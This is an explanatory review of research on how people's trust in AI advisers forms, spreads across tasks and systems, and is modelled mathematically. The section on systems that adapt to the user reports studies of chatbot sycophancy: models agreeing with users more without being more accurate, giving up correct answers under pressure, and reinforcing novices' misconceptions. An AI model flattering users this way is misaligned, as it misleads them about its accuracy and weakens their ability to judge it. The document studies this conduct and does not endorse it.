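If a user is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, both will be right in 54% of cases and both will be wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 58%. If the user treats every disagreement as the AI's mistake, the AI will seem to be right only 58% of the time.

A user who answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly, and judges an AI by how often it agrees with them, would think even a perfect AI was only 60% accurate, because it would disagree with them whenever they were wrong. An AI that guessed at random would seem 50% accurate. Over 50 questions, a 90% accurate AI would agree with the user about 29 times and the random one about 25 times, a difference that chance could easily hide.

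Users who know how often they themselves are right can correct for this. Someone who knows they are right 60% of the time, and sees the AI agree with them 58% of the time, can work out that the AI is right 90% of the time. If they mistakenly thought they were right 80% of the time, they would estimate the AI's accuracy at only 63%.

When the AI makes the same mistake as the user, the user's estimate of its accuracy goes up, because the user takes the agreement as a sign that the AI was right. The table shows what the same user would see over 100 questions with two different AIs.

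| AI's accuracy | Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Unrelated to the user's | 54 | 4 | 58% |
| 90% | All shared with the user | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| 70% | Unrelated to the user's | 42 | 12 | 54% |
| 70% | All shared with the user | 60 | 30 | 90% |

An AI that is right 70% of the time and makes only mistakes the user also makes will seem far better than one that is right 90% of the time but makes mistakes unrelated to the user's.

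Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people make this error. Their 46 participants judged which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After each first answer, one of four simulated human advisers gave an opinion. Each adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time, and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. The adviser who was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time repeated most of the participant's mistakes.

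Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They trusted accurate advisers more, and gave some extra trust to those who agreed with them. Among participants who heard no tone, stated trust depended on agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Accurate advisers still influenced these participants' decisions slightly more than inaccurate ones did (p = 0.05), although agreement mattered more.

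One way users can tell a good AI adviser from a bad one without feedback is to give more weight to its agreement when they feel sure of their own answers. Suppose a user is right 95% of the time when sure and 50% when guessing. When sure, they will agree with a 90% accurate AI 86% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 59% of the time. When guessing, they will agree with either AI half the time, so they can't use those questions to tell the two apart. This method fails if the user is often sure and wrong.

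### Lu and Yin's experiments

Lu and Yin tested the same idea with machine advice in three experiments, using data from real speed-dating events. Participants read about two people who had met and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

In the first experiment, 301 people made predictions on 20 questions that most people answer confidently but not always correctly. The model was right on 14 of the 20 in every group, but the researchers chose its errors so that its predictions matched the majority's in 40, 70 or 100% of cases, depending on the group. Participants' own first answers matched the model's 45, 67 and 90% of the time, respectively. They never learned whether the model was right.

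Everyone then made ten harder predictions, and the model gave all groups the same advice. Compared with people who had agreed with the model least often, those who had agreed most often were more likely to switch to its answer (d = 0.49), trusted it more and thought it was more accurate. Their final answers matched the model's more often even when it was wrong, so their extra reliance did not show that they had learned when to follow it.

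In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 predictions that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. They then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer significantly affected their reliance. With the 80% accurate model, people it had agreed with more often still thought it more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model and then learned that it was accurate may have begun to doubt themselves.

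The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people tended to be when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When people disagreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed. Otherwise, these disagreements had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may therefore ignore one of the few warnings they get. This result is less secure than the first two because the main analysis left out about a quarter of participants to keep agreement similar across the groups.

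### AI systems that adapt to the user

The models in these experiments did not change their answers to suit the user, but chatbots may do so, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users more often without being right more often, so agreement is a worse guide to its accuracy.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, with a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong or different answer, the default version ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions, average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the default and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version.

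Participants in Naveed and Fain's study were discussing opinions, so they had few chances to see which version was more accurate. The accuracy-first version also seemed less respectful, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked its disagreement or its tone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise reports that people had more confidence in the capability and reliability of a model that affirmed their views.

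### Plausible answers and polished ones

An answer's presentation is a weak guide to its accuracy. In a review of earlier experiments, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) report in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* that people trust fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they are correct. People also trust answers that cite references, even invented ones, until they check the references. A confident tone also increases trust.

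Plausibility is a better guide to whether the AI is right if the user knows the subject. Choudhury and colleagues had clinicians rate their trust in each AI recommendation on a seven-point scale before they learned whether it was right. The clinicians rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than correct ones. In one group, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, which had the first wrong recommendation.

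Even so, the clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. If they had received no feedback and assumed their decisions were right, the AI would have seemed correct in 66% of cases, although its true accuracy was 48%.

Feedback followed every case, so the study can't show how trust would have developed without it. Feedback alone also didn't determine how trust changed. One group's trust fell by about 0.06 points per case, or roughly a point over the session, while the other group's held steady after feedback on just as many errors.

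### What outcome feedback changes

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared outcome feedback with explanations of how an AI reached its predictions. Its two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, used speed-dating data. Participants estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Some saw an explanation with the estimate, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

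The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moved from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who moves from 30% to 50% when the AI says 70% has a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of explanations was about half as large or smaller, and mostly not statistically significant.

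Feedback probably helped because the AI was better than the participants. Without feedback, they could assume the AI was wrong when it disagreed with them, as in the example of the user who is right 60% of the time. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose a statistical model less often after seeing its results, even though it outperformed them. They had to predict exact rankings, so nearly every forecast was visibly off by some amount, whereas a prediction about whether a couple wants a second date is either right or wrong.

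In the groups with feedback, people who gave the AI's advice more weight on one case also tended to do so on the next. Ahn and colleagues conclude that feedback increases trust over time, but this result is more direct evidence that reliance carries over from case to case than that it grows. The further people had moved toward an AI estimate that was worse than their own first one, the less weight they gave the next piece of advice. Neither pattern appeared in the groups without feedback, where people could not tell when the AI's estimate was worse than their own.

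The extra reliance improved accuracy little, and the improvement was significant in only one of the two experiments. People went beyond the AI's estimate in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without it, and moved away from the estimate in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without it. One possible reason is that each outcome is either yes or no. If the AI estimates a 70% chance that a couple wants a second date and they do, the estimate may seem too low, so the user goes beyond the next one.

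### Errors that nobody notices

An error can lower trust only if the user notices or suspects it. Suppose someone has seen an AI give eight right answers and two wrong ones, so they estimate its reliability at 80%. The next answer is wrong. If they notice, their estimate falls to 73%. If they can't judge the answer and leave it out of the count, the estimate stays at 80%. If they think the answer is right, it rises to 82%.

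When users count every unnoticed error as a success, an AI that is right a fraction r of the time will seem right 1 − (1 − r)d of the time, where d is the share of its errors that they notice. For example, an AI that is right 80% of the time will seem right 95% of the time if users notice a quarter of its errors. It will seem more reliable than an AI that is right 90% of the time and makes only obvious mistakes.

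Errors that match what the user already believes are especially hard to notice. In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. A highly sycophantic version of the chatbot reinforced its users' misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did poorly. Most said they had not noticed its sycophancy.

In an online survey in the winter of 2024–25, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One unsure respondent wrote, "I can't rule out being affected". The true share is probably higher than 68%, since people can report only the errors they recognized.

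About half (49%) said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust does not necessarily mean that people missed the errors, because some had been skeptical from the start. But 51% checked only some answers, and 11% never checked any. Some selective checkers went by gut feeling and verified an answer only if it seemed strange. This catches errors that look odd but misses plausible ones, and users may think it works better than it does because they never see the errors they missed.

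When people discover an old error, trust can fall a long way at once, and this can be reasonable. Suppose someone has accepted 50 answers as correct and then learns that one was invented. They now know that a false answer can get past them, so they have less reason to believe that the other 49 were right. Their estimate of the AI's accuracy can therefore fall further than from 100% to 98%, which is the change from counting the one known error. A few respondents seem to have reacted this way during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now felt insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

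## How trust and distrust spread to other tasks and systems

The survey respondent who considered giving up ChatGPT altogether was generalizing from one kind of error to everything the system does. Trust and distrust can spread in at least four ways, and whether each is reasonable depends on what the original task or system has in common with the new one.

| Trust or distrust spreads to | Example | The inference is sound if |
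|---|---|---|
| Another task of the same system | A chatbot gets a tax question wrong, and the user stops asking it about pensions | Both tasks need the same knowledge or skill |
| Another feature of the same product | A car's cruise control brakes for no reason, and the driver stops using the parking aid | The features share sensors or software, or the maker tests all of them poorly |
| Another system of the same kind | One bank's chatbot invents a fee, and a customer avoids another bank's chatbot | Both chatbots run on the same model or have the same weakness |
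| The people who use the system | A doctor's AI misreads a scan, and the patient doubts the doctor | The doctor chose the AI badly or should have caught the error |

After finding a fault in one system, it can be reasonable to trust another less if the two might share software. Suppose a user thinks that one translation app in ten has a serious fault, and then finds such a fault in app A. If app B runs the same software, it has the fault too. If its software is unrelated, the chance of a fault is still 10%. A user who thinks there is a 30% chance that the apps share software should therefore put the chance of a fault in B at 37% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10%). Distrust spreads too far when people overestimate how much two systems share.

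### Trust in one component and in the whole system

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated process plant. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. Operators seem to have limited their distrust roughly as an engineer would, although any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

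This result may not be reliable. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiments, by Lee and others in 2021. FORRT classes the attempt as failed because its data patterns were inconsistent with the original ones, but does not specify whether the result about spread was one of the inconsistencies.

Later researchers distinguish the strategy of judging each part of a system by its own record (component-specific trust) from that of judging every part by the record of the whole (system-wide trust). Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other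 automated features.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice tested whether people trust each automated aid separately or trust the system as a whole. Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid. The aids were right 100, 85 or 75% of the time, depending on the condition, and participants could accept or ignore their reports. An unreliable aid made people treat a perfect one beside it as less reliable. Keller and Rice measured how participants used the aids, so "system-wide trust" here strictly means system-wide reliance.

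The experiment was small, and the faulty aid made up half of the system. If people pooled the two records, an aid that was always right and one that was right 75% of the time would both seem 87.5% reliable. One faulty aid among many should do less harm to trust in the others, because pooling seven perfect aids with one that is right 70% of the time gives 96%.

In follow-up experiments with four and eight gauges, reported by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, people still tended to group the aids together. The four-gauge experiment had no flying task, so a shortage of attention cannot be the only reason for this grouping. With eight gauges, false alarms caused distrust to spread more than misses did.

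These findings seem to conflict with Muir and Moray's, but the aids in the gauge experiments all did the same job, so people had more reason to assume they shared a design than they would for two independent parts of a plant. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads between devices with little in common. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight, either with the oxygen masks dropping by mistake or without that failure. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video monitor. Another 120 people did the same for a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Rice and colleagues report that distrust spread to the other devices in both cases. But their main test averaged trust over all five devices, including the failed one, so it can't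 show how far trust in the other four fell. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in both the working devices and the broken one.

### From one answer to another

A language model can do so many tasks that users must judge its ability at most of them from the few they have tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

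People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. This is often sensible, since knowing about a television comedy is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those pairs.

The researchers also used this predictor to compare the effects of right and wrong answers. For 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that a person would revise their estimate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because the survey pairs were chosen in a way that favored those that change people's minds. The gap between the figures, however, reflects a pattern in the survey data. It resembles the negativity asymmetry, but concerns how often people revise a belief rather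 than how far. Like that asymmetry, it is not necessarily a bias.

When people generalize from one answer to another, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. Users of the first model might learn that it fails at calculus and give it only arithmetic, so every answer they get is right. Users of the second might see it succeed at multivariable calculus and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equally many questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

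Real models have shown similar gaps. Llama 2, a model released by Meta in 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

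Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models, all now long out of date, on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' performance. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and a much smaller model, Alpaca, highest (0.392). Someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it might weigh answers this way. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

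Those scores differ only slightly. Because errors are weighted so heavily, each score is close to the average doubt people would feel about a model's wrong answers. For both models, people would have given those answers just over a 60% chance of being right. The score also adjusts for the number of errors, so making fewer of them barely improves GPT-4's score. A cautious user might therefore still receive fewer wrong answers from GPT-4 but be slightly worse at guessing which answers are wrong.

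### Checking an AI on familiar ground

Many users most need an AI's help on subjects they don't know well enough to judge its answers. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) recreated this situation with 300 people. Half saw pictures of shapes and half saw pictures of animals, all labeled by a simulated AI. Some pictures were familiar, such as circles or cats. Others were almost impossible to judge, such as invented shapes with names like "Pyrangle" or a wild goat called a markhor. Participants said whether each label was accurate, and nobody told them whether they were right.

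People were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar picture if it had just labeled a familiar one correctly rather than incorrectly. The odds of acceptance were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. If people accepted half of the labels after an error, they would accept about 61 or 62% after a correct label.

Part of this effect may come from earlier pictures as well as the latest one. The AI was right about 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Most labels on familiar pictures in the middle ten were wrong, and people who lost trust during those ten would have accepted fewer labels throughout them.

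The AI's accuracy on familiar pictures was a useful clue here to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, because both fell at the same time. Even so, participants judged only about half of the labels on unfamiliar pictures correctly, no better than guessing. With a real system, accuracy on familiar tasks can also be misleading. A historian who finds a chatbot reliable on the French Revolution has learned little about whether it will give the safe dose of a drug correctly. Pareek and colleagues suggest letting users try an AI on familiar tasks where it is about as accurate as it is on unfamiliar ones.

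### A model of similarity between tasks

Distrust also carried over from one type of question to another in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Soh, Xie and colleagues examined whether trust spreads more between similar tasks in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018). They recruited 32 people and used a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The robot's tasks involved picking up objects or navigating a room, and the car's involved parking or handling junctions and other traffic.

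Participants rated their trust in a machine's ability to do three tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated the three again. For a robot doing household tasks, the final trust rating for a task differed from trust in the watched tasks by 0.28 points on the seven-point scale if the task was in the same category, and by 1.78 points if it was in the other category. Trust also changed more for tasks in the same category as the watched ones than for tasks in the other category.

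Soh and colleagues report that some trust also spread between categories, but this evidence is weaker because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Someone who wavered between a 4 and a 5 for no particular reason would count as having changed their trust, so the average change would be above zero even if no trust had spread.

Soh and colleagues model trust as a function that assigns a level to every task, whereas most earlier mathematical models gave each user a single level of trust in a machine. In their Bayesian version, a written description of each task, such as "Pick and place a glass cup", determines its position in a space where tasks that people think of as similar lie close together. When a user sees the machine attempt one task, the model updates the user's trust in all tasks, with the largest changes for those closest to the one attempted.

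In the simplest form of this kind of model, one observed attempt at task A changes trust in task B by

change in trust in B = s × change in trust in A,

where s is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. A common choice is s = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the tasks. Suppose a robot drops a glass cup, and the user's trust in its ability to handle glass cups falls by 20 points. With invented distances, trust in its other tasks would fall as follows.

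| Task | Distance from the failed task | Similarity | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a glass cup | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Pick up a plastic cup | 0.5 | 0.88 | 18 |
| Pick up a lemon | 1 | 0.61 | 12 |
| Go to the door | 2 | 0.14 | 3 |

Trust seems to carry over differently from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard. This simple form misses the difference because it treats similarity as the same in both directions, so it predicts the same gain in trust in the other task whether the success was at the harder or the easier one. After the household robot succeeded, trust carried over better to tasks that participants thought easier. Vafa and colleagues' predictor likewise implies that people learn little about a model's ability in chemistry from a right answer to a simple question about color, but more from a wrong one. This fits the earlier finding that people treat errors on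 easy tasks as signs of wider failure.

Soh and colleagues also built a neural network that relies on fewer assumptions about how trust changes, and a hybrid of the two approaches. All three predicted trust for new users and new tasks better than earlier models, and the hybrid did best.

### From one government algorithm to another

People may also treat separate AI systems as if they were one. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on errors in public services. In the first study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

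The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology, who read about other benefit errors. A later study that included a 16-question test found that knowing more about AI did not reduce the gap either.

Everyone in these comparisons had read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more errors. To limit this problem, Longoni and colleagues told participants in some later studies that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, and the gap remained.

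Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are more alike than people are. In the study that best supports this explanation, some participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. A general dislike of algorithms would probably have persisted despite that information. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

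The spread of distrust could keep people from services they need. Some participants read that an algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan, then imagined their own state using an algorithm to decide their claim. Others read about a person's errors and imagined a person deciding. The first group said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits, averaging 3.15 on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", compared with 2.63 for the second group. For cash assistance to families with children, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. The choices were hypothetical, and most people still leaned toward applying.

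Longoni and colleagues consider the inference weak because agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own. It would be stronger for two chatbots that run on the same language model, but users often can't tell which model a company uses.

### The expert, the AI and the team

When an expert works with an AI, an error by either could affect trust in the other. Two experiments from 2026 tested only cases where the expert made an error and the AI was always right, so they do not show how an AI's error affects trust in an expert who relied on it.

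In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser at first missed that a course was not allowed. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the error in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

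The error still reduced trust in the adviser. When no AI was involved, trust averaged 63.9 out of 100 with the error and 84.6 without it. When the adviser consulted the AI, the averages were 67.3 and 83.3. The AI's involvement did not significantly change the size of the drop.

Trust in the AI did not change significantly after it caught a mistake, although the researchers had expected trust to rise. This may be because participants never saw how the AI worked or its confidence level. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell significantly on two of three questions, but the effects were weaker than those on ratings of the adviser.

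In the second experiment by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 participants imagined that they were patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two errors or none, and corrected any errors before finishing the scan. When the researchers combined the results with those of the first experiment, they found that errors lowered every rating of the expert across all 323 people. Among the 219 who had seen an AI at work, errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI or the team. The researchers did not compare the two effects directly, so the results do not prove that the expert lost more trust than the AI did.

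How the AI was used also affected opinions of the technician. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked it for help, and 4.61 when there was no AI. Ratings of the course adviser did not follow this pattern. In written comments, some participants took a request for the AI's help as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it showed care.

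## Equations for how trust changes

Each of the four equations below represents a user's trust in a system as a single level and predicts it from the system's record of successes and errors. Researchers can use such an equation to work out where trust will settle, whether the order of errors matters and whether the damage from an error ever disappears.

### Lee and Moray's time-series equation

Lee and Moray started with a regression that predicted trust from the pasteurization plant's current performance and any current fault, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. The regression had no memory, so it implied that trust returns to normal as soon as a fault ends. Lee and Moray therefore added the values from the previous trial. Raeth and Reising give the fitted numbers:

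T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust on trial t, from 1 to 10.
- F(t) is the size of the fault: 0 for none, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for an average pump error of 15, 20, 30 or 35%.
- P(t) is the plant's performance, from 0 to 100.
- a(t) is random noise.

If performance stays at 70 and there are no faults, trust settles at about 8.0. A 30% fault that lasts one trial lowers it to 5.8. Trust returns to 7.6 on the next trial, then rises slowly toward 8.0. If the fault continues, trust falls to 5.8, then 5.4, then 5.2, and approaches 4.9. A real fault would also reduce the plant's output, and each 10 points of lost performance would lower trust by a further 0.6 on the same trial.

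In the experiment, a pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another, according to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024). Lee reports that the effects of both kinds of fault were spread over several trials, and the equation reproduces this. Lee and Moray found that adding values from two and three trials back did not improve the fit.

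The equation describes recovery less well. It predicts that trust returns fully to 8.0 once performance recovers, whereas Lee and See describe an incomplete recovery. For trust to stay one point lower, performance would have to stay about 9 points lower. The equation is also linear, so the tenth fault lowers trust as much as the first, and predictions can fall outside the scale. At a performance of 100 with no faults, trust would settle at 11.4 out of 10.

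Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing explains why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that the equation is hard to apply elsewhere because it requires measures of performance and faults specific to the plant. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions introduced trust as one of four criteria for assessing the plant's performance, which may have encouraged participants to base their trust ratings on performance.

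Dekarske and colleagues used a more recent equation of the same family. Their 80 participants counted unusual circles in a hidden grid over 63 trials, with an automated searcher that reported 20, 50 or 100% of the ones it found. This percentage changed from trial to trial for one group and every 21 trials for the other. In the first group, a time-series equation did better than a regression without memory. The researchers suggest that people may have given extra weight to recent trials.

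### Closing a fixed share of the distance

A first-order model is simpler. On each trial, trust moves a fixed share of the way toward a final level:

T(n) = T(n−1) + k × [T\* − T(n−1)]

Here T(n) is trust after n trials, T\* is the final level, and k is the share of the remaining distance that trust covers in one trial. If trust starts at 50, the final level is 80 and k is 0.1, trust rises to 53 after one trial, 69.5 after ten and 78.7 after 30. At this rate, trust covers half of the remaining distance about every seven trials.

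The model comes from an experiment in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017), which found that trust stabilized as people kept using the same system. Guo and Yang describe the average user's path as first-order. However, the 2017 experiment measured trust as the average of all ratings so far. That average becomes steadier as ratings accumulate, even if the latest ratings still swing up and down, so the result is weaker evidence that trust itself settles.

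The first-order model describes the average path of trust well enough, but it has no separate terms for successes and errors, so it cannot predict how far one error lowers trust. It also doesn't explain the final level, which researchers have to estimate from the ratings.

Akash and colleagues, whose model Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, replaced the single final level with three targets. Trust moves toward the user's latest experience, a weighted average of their past trust, and their fixed initial expectation. The average of past trust slows every change, including recovery, but it eventually matches current trust and stops having any effect. The expectation continues to affect trust indefinitely. For example, if experience has twice the weight of expectation, trust will settle at 0.8 when experience is steady at 0.9 and the expectation is 0.6.

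### Weighted counting

Guo and Yang's model keeps two running totals, A for successes and B for errors:

- after a success, A increases by ws;
- after an error, B increases by wf;
- predicted trust = A / (A + B).

Each user has their own weights, ws and wf, and their own starting values of A and B, which represent what that user expected beforehand. With equal weights, the model is the plain counting rule. The model treats each actual rating as a random draw from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose mean is the predicted trust. The curve narrows as A and B grow, so the model predicts that a user's ratings will become less scattered.

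A user who starts with A = 80 and B = 20 has a trust of 0.80. If the weights are 20 for a success and 50 for an error, an error on the first trial would lower trust by 27 points. After 18 successes and two errors, another error would lower it by 6 points, and after 180 successes and 20 errors, by less than 1. The gain from a success also shrinks, from 3 points on the first trial to less than 0.1 after those 200 trials.

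The level at which trust settles follows directly. After n trials with an aid of reliability r, the user has seen about rn successes and (1 − r)n errors. A has therefore grown by rn × ws and B by (1 − r)n × wf. When n is large, the starting values no longer matter and n cancels, which leaves

plateau = r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf).

With weights of 20 and 50, the plateau is 0.78 for an aid that is right 90% of the time (18 / 23) and 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time (14 / 29). With equal weights, the plateaus would be 0.90 and 0.70.

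Even when errors carry extra weight, a success can move trust further than an error if trust is low. With these weights, an error has the larger effect whenever trust is above 0.50. After long use, this threshold drops to about 0.29, and below it a success has the larger effect. Someone who deeply distrusts an aid should therefore react more to a success than to an error. Researchers could test this prediction with an aid that is usually wrong.

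The plateau formula also works backwards. Given the reliability and the level at which trust settled, it yields the ratio wf / ws:

wf / ws = [r / (1 − r)] ÷ [T / (1 − T)].

The table applies this to the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues. It uses participants' ratings after the last trial and their scores on a 12-item trust questionnaire they filled in afterwards.

| Aid's reliability | Final rating | Implied wf / ws | Questionnaire score | Implied wf / ws |
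|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 1.8 | 50.6 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 1.4 | 54.1 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 2.0 | 64.9 | 4.9 |

The ratios are only illustrative, because they treat ratings as probabilities and assume that trust had settled. A single ratio of 1.7 fits the ratings well, giving final levels of 58, 70 and 84, all within 4 points of the actual averages. But the questionnaire gives much larger ratios for the same people and aid, so the apparent extra weight on errors depends heavily on how researchers ask about trust.

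Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant and that the user immediately learns whether it succeeded. Their model predicted drone users' ratings better than Lee and Moray's equation did, which they think is partly because its changes in trust get smaller over time and because its predictions cannot leave the rating scale. Researchers still use the model. *Learning to Lie* (2025) applies it to teams of several people and one AI, in which each person keeps separate totals for every teammate and for themselves.

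### Error correction with two learning rates

An error-correction rule needs no totals. The user compares the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for an error, with their current trust, and moves part of the way toward it:

- after a success, T increases by αs × (1 − T);
- after an error, T decreases by αf × T.

The learning rates αs and αf are the fractions of the gap that the user closes. Psychologists call the version with a single rate the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and Li and Steyvers based their model of stated confidence on it.

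Trust stops drifting when average gains equal average losses, so that r × αs × (1 − T) = (1 − r) × αf × T. Solving for T gives

plateau = r·αs / (r·αs + (1 − r)·αf).

This has the same form as the plateau for weighted counting, with learning rates in place of weights. The final ratings in the picture experiment would imply the same ratios between the learning rates (1.8, 1.4 and 2.0), so they can't show which of the two models is right.

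If the learning rate is 0.05 after a success and 0.15 after an error, and the aid is right 90% of the time, trust levels off at 0.75. One error then cuts trust to about 0.64, and eight successes restore it. At a trust of 0.90, recovering from an error takes 17 successes, because each success closes only a fixed share of the gap between current trust and full trust, and that gap is already small. This is close to the roughly 20 successes that Reichenbach and colleagues estimated for the students in their simulated spacecraft study.

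Under this rule, trust never settles at a fixed value, because each error removes 15% of the user's current trust, however long they have worked with the aid. In the example, trust keeps fluctuating around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average over many such users is smooth because they encounter errors at different times, and it follows the first-order model exactly. Its final level is the plateau, and its k is r·αs + (1 − r)·αf, here 0.06. Average trust can therefore follow a first-order curve even if every individual's trust drops sharply and recovers slowly.

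*Adjust for Trust* tried a version with one learning rate in which the AI's stated confidence, c, sets the target. On a scale from −1 to 1, trust moves toward c after a correct answer and toward −c after a wrong one. A confident error therefore lowers trust more than a hesitant one. A correct answer can also lower trust if the AI's confidence is below the user's current level of trust. This agrees with Dhuliawala and colleagues' finding that people bet less after correct answers that the AI had given with low confidence.

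### Where counting and error correction disagree

Changing when a single error occurs distinguishes the two rules. The table follows a user through 20 answers, 19 right and one wrong, with the error either first or last. Trust starts at 75 out of 100. The counting rule uses A = 75, B = 25 and weights of 20 and 50, and the error-correcting rule uses learning rates of 0.05 and 0.15.

| | Counting, error first | Counting, error last | Error correction, error first | Error correction, error last |
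|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error | 75 | 95 | 75 | 91 |
| Fall after the error | 25 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Trust after all 20 answers | 86 | 86 | 86 | 77 |

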